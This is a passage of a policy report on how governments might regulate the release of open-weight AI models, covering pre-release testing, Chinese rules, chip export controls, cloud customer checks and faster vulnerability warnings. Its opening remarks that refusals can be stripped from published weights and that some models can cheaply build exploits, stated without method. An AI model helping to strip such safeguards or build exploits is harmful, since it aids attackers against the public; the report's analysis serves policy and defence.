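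The refusal figures matter to a company that wants a safe chatbot, but anyone who has the weights can remove an American model's refusals too. More American open-weight models would therefore do little to stop deliberate misuse, and a model better than the Chinese ones could make that misuse worse. The institute accepts that the models must be strong enough to attract users yet safe enough to publish, and that this range is narrow.

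A schedule can also pressure evaluators, as Moonshot's announced date did with Kimi K3. The proposal avoids this only if a failed or unfinished evaluation postpones the release and the developer keeps its legal protection in the meantime. Otherwise, a company would have a financial reason to rush the tests.

### Developers abroad

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so rules in the US and Europe miss much of the problem unless China has similar ones. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service, so they give the state far more control over chatbots than over weights. In a non-binding safety framework updated in September 2025, Chinese authorities warn that defects in open-source base models can spread to anything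 built on them. DeepSeek has a separate approval process for weights as a matter of company policy, but the law does not require it.

The United States and China have not announced a common rule on publishing weights. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests. An agreement on hacking looks harder to reach, since both governments use hacking tools themselves.

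Without an agreement, the US can make strong models harder to build abroad. Infocom reports that Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and lawmakers tried to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. Export controls can delay future models but don't affect models already public.

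ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It argues that if American companies held each model back six more months for testing, Chinese companies would start learning from it about six months later too, so the US could regulate its own companies without losing much of its lead. If the estimate is right, American release rules would also slow Chinese open-weight models, though defenders would benefit only if they could use the American models during the delay.

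### Is a ban unenforceable?

Semafor and Tom Uren both argue that governments should prepare for everyone to have access to powerful models. Their argument holds against a ban on possession, because copies are easy to hide and the people most likely to misuse them are the least likely to obey. A ban would mainly burden organisations such as Hugging Face, which needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in.

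Governments can control who runs Kimi K3 more easily than who has a copy. Its weights alone would fill 12 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so a user would probably need two servers with eight processors each, which would cost $64 an hour at the rent of $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier. Criminals can afford this, but most would have to rent from a cloud company. Governments can require cloud companies to identify large customers and investigate reports of abuse. Such a rule would miss state agencies, foreign clouds and smaller models like GLM-5.3-Flash, which can build some exploits very cheaply, but it could still make large attacks slower and easier to trace.

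Governments can also reduce the damage a published model can do. Özcan and colleagues want stronger cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure and closer exchange between AI safety institutes and the agencies that protect it. A law could also set a date by which hospitals, utilities and public bodies must replace software that no longer receives fixes, such as old versions of PHP. This would help regardless of which model an attacker uses or where its developer is based.

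Warnings are the cheapest measure left to governments after a model's weights are published, and they are more useful the sooner they arrive. CAISI took three weeks to test GLM-5.2. If it had the staff and processors to test each major open-weight model within a few days, it could tell defenders which kinds of flaw to fix first, before most attackers had learned to use the model well.
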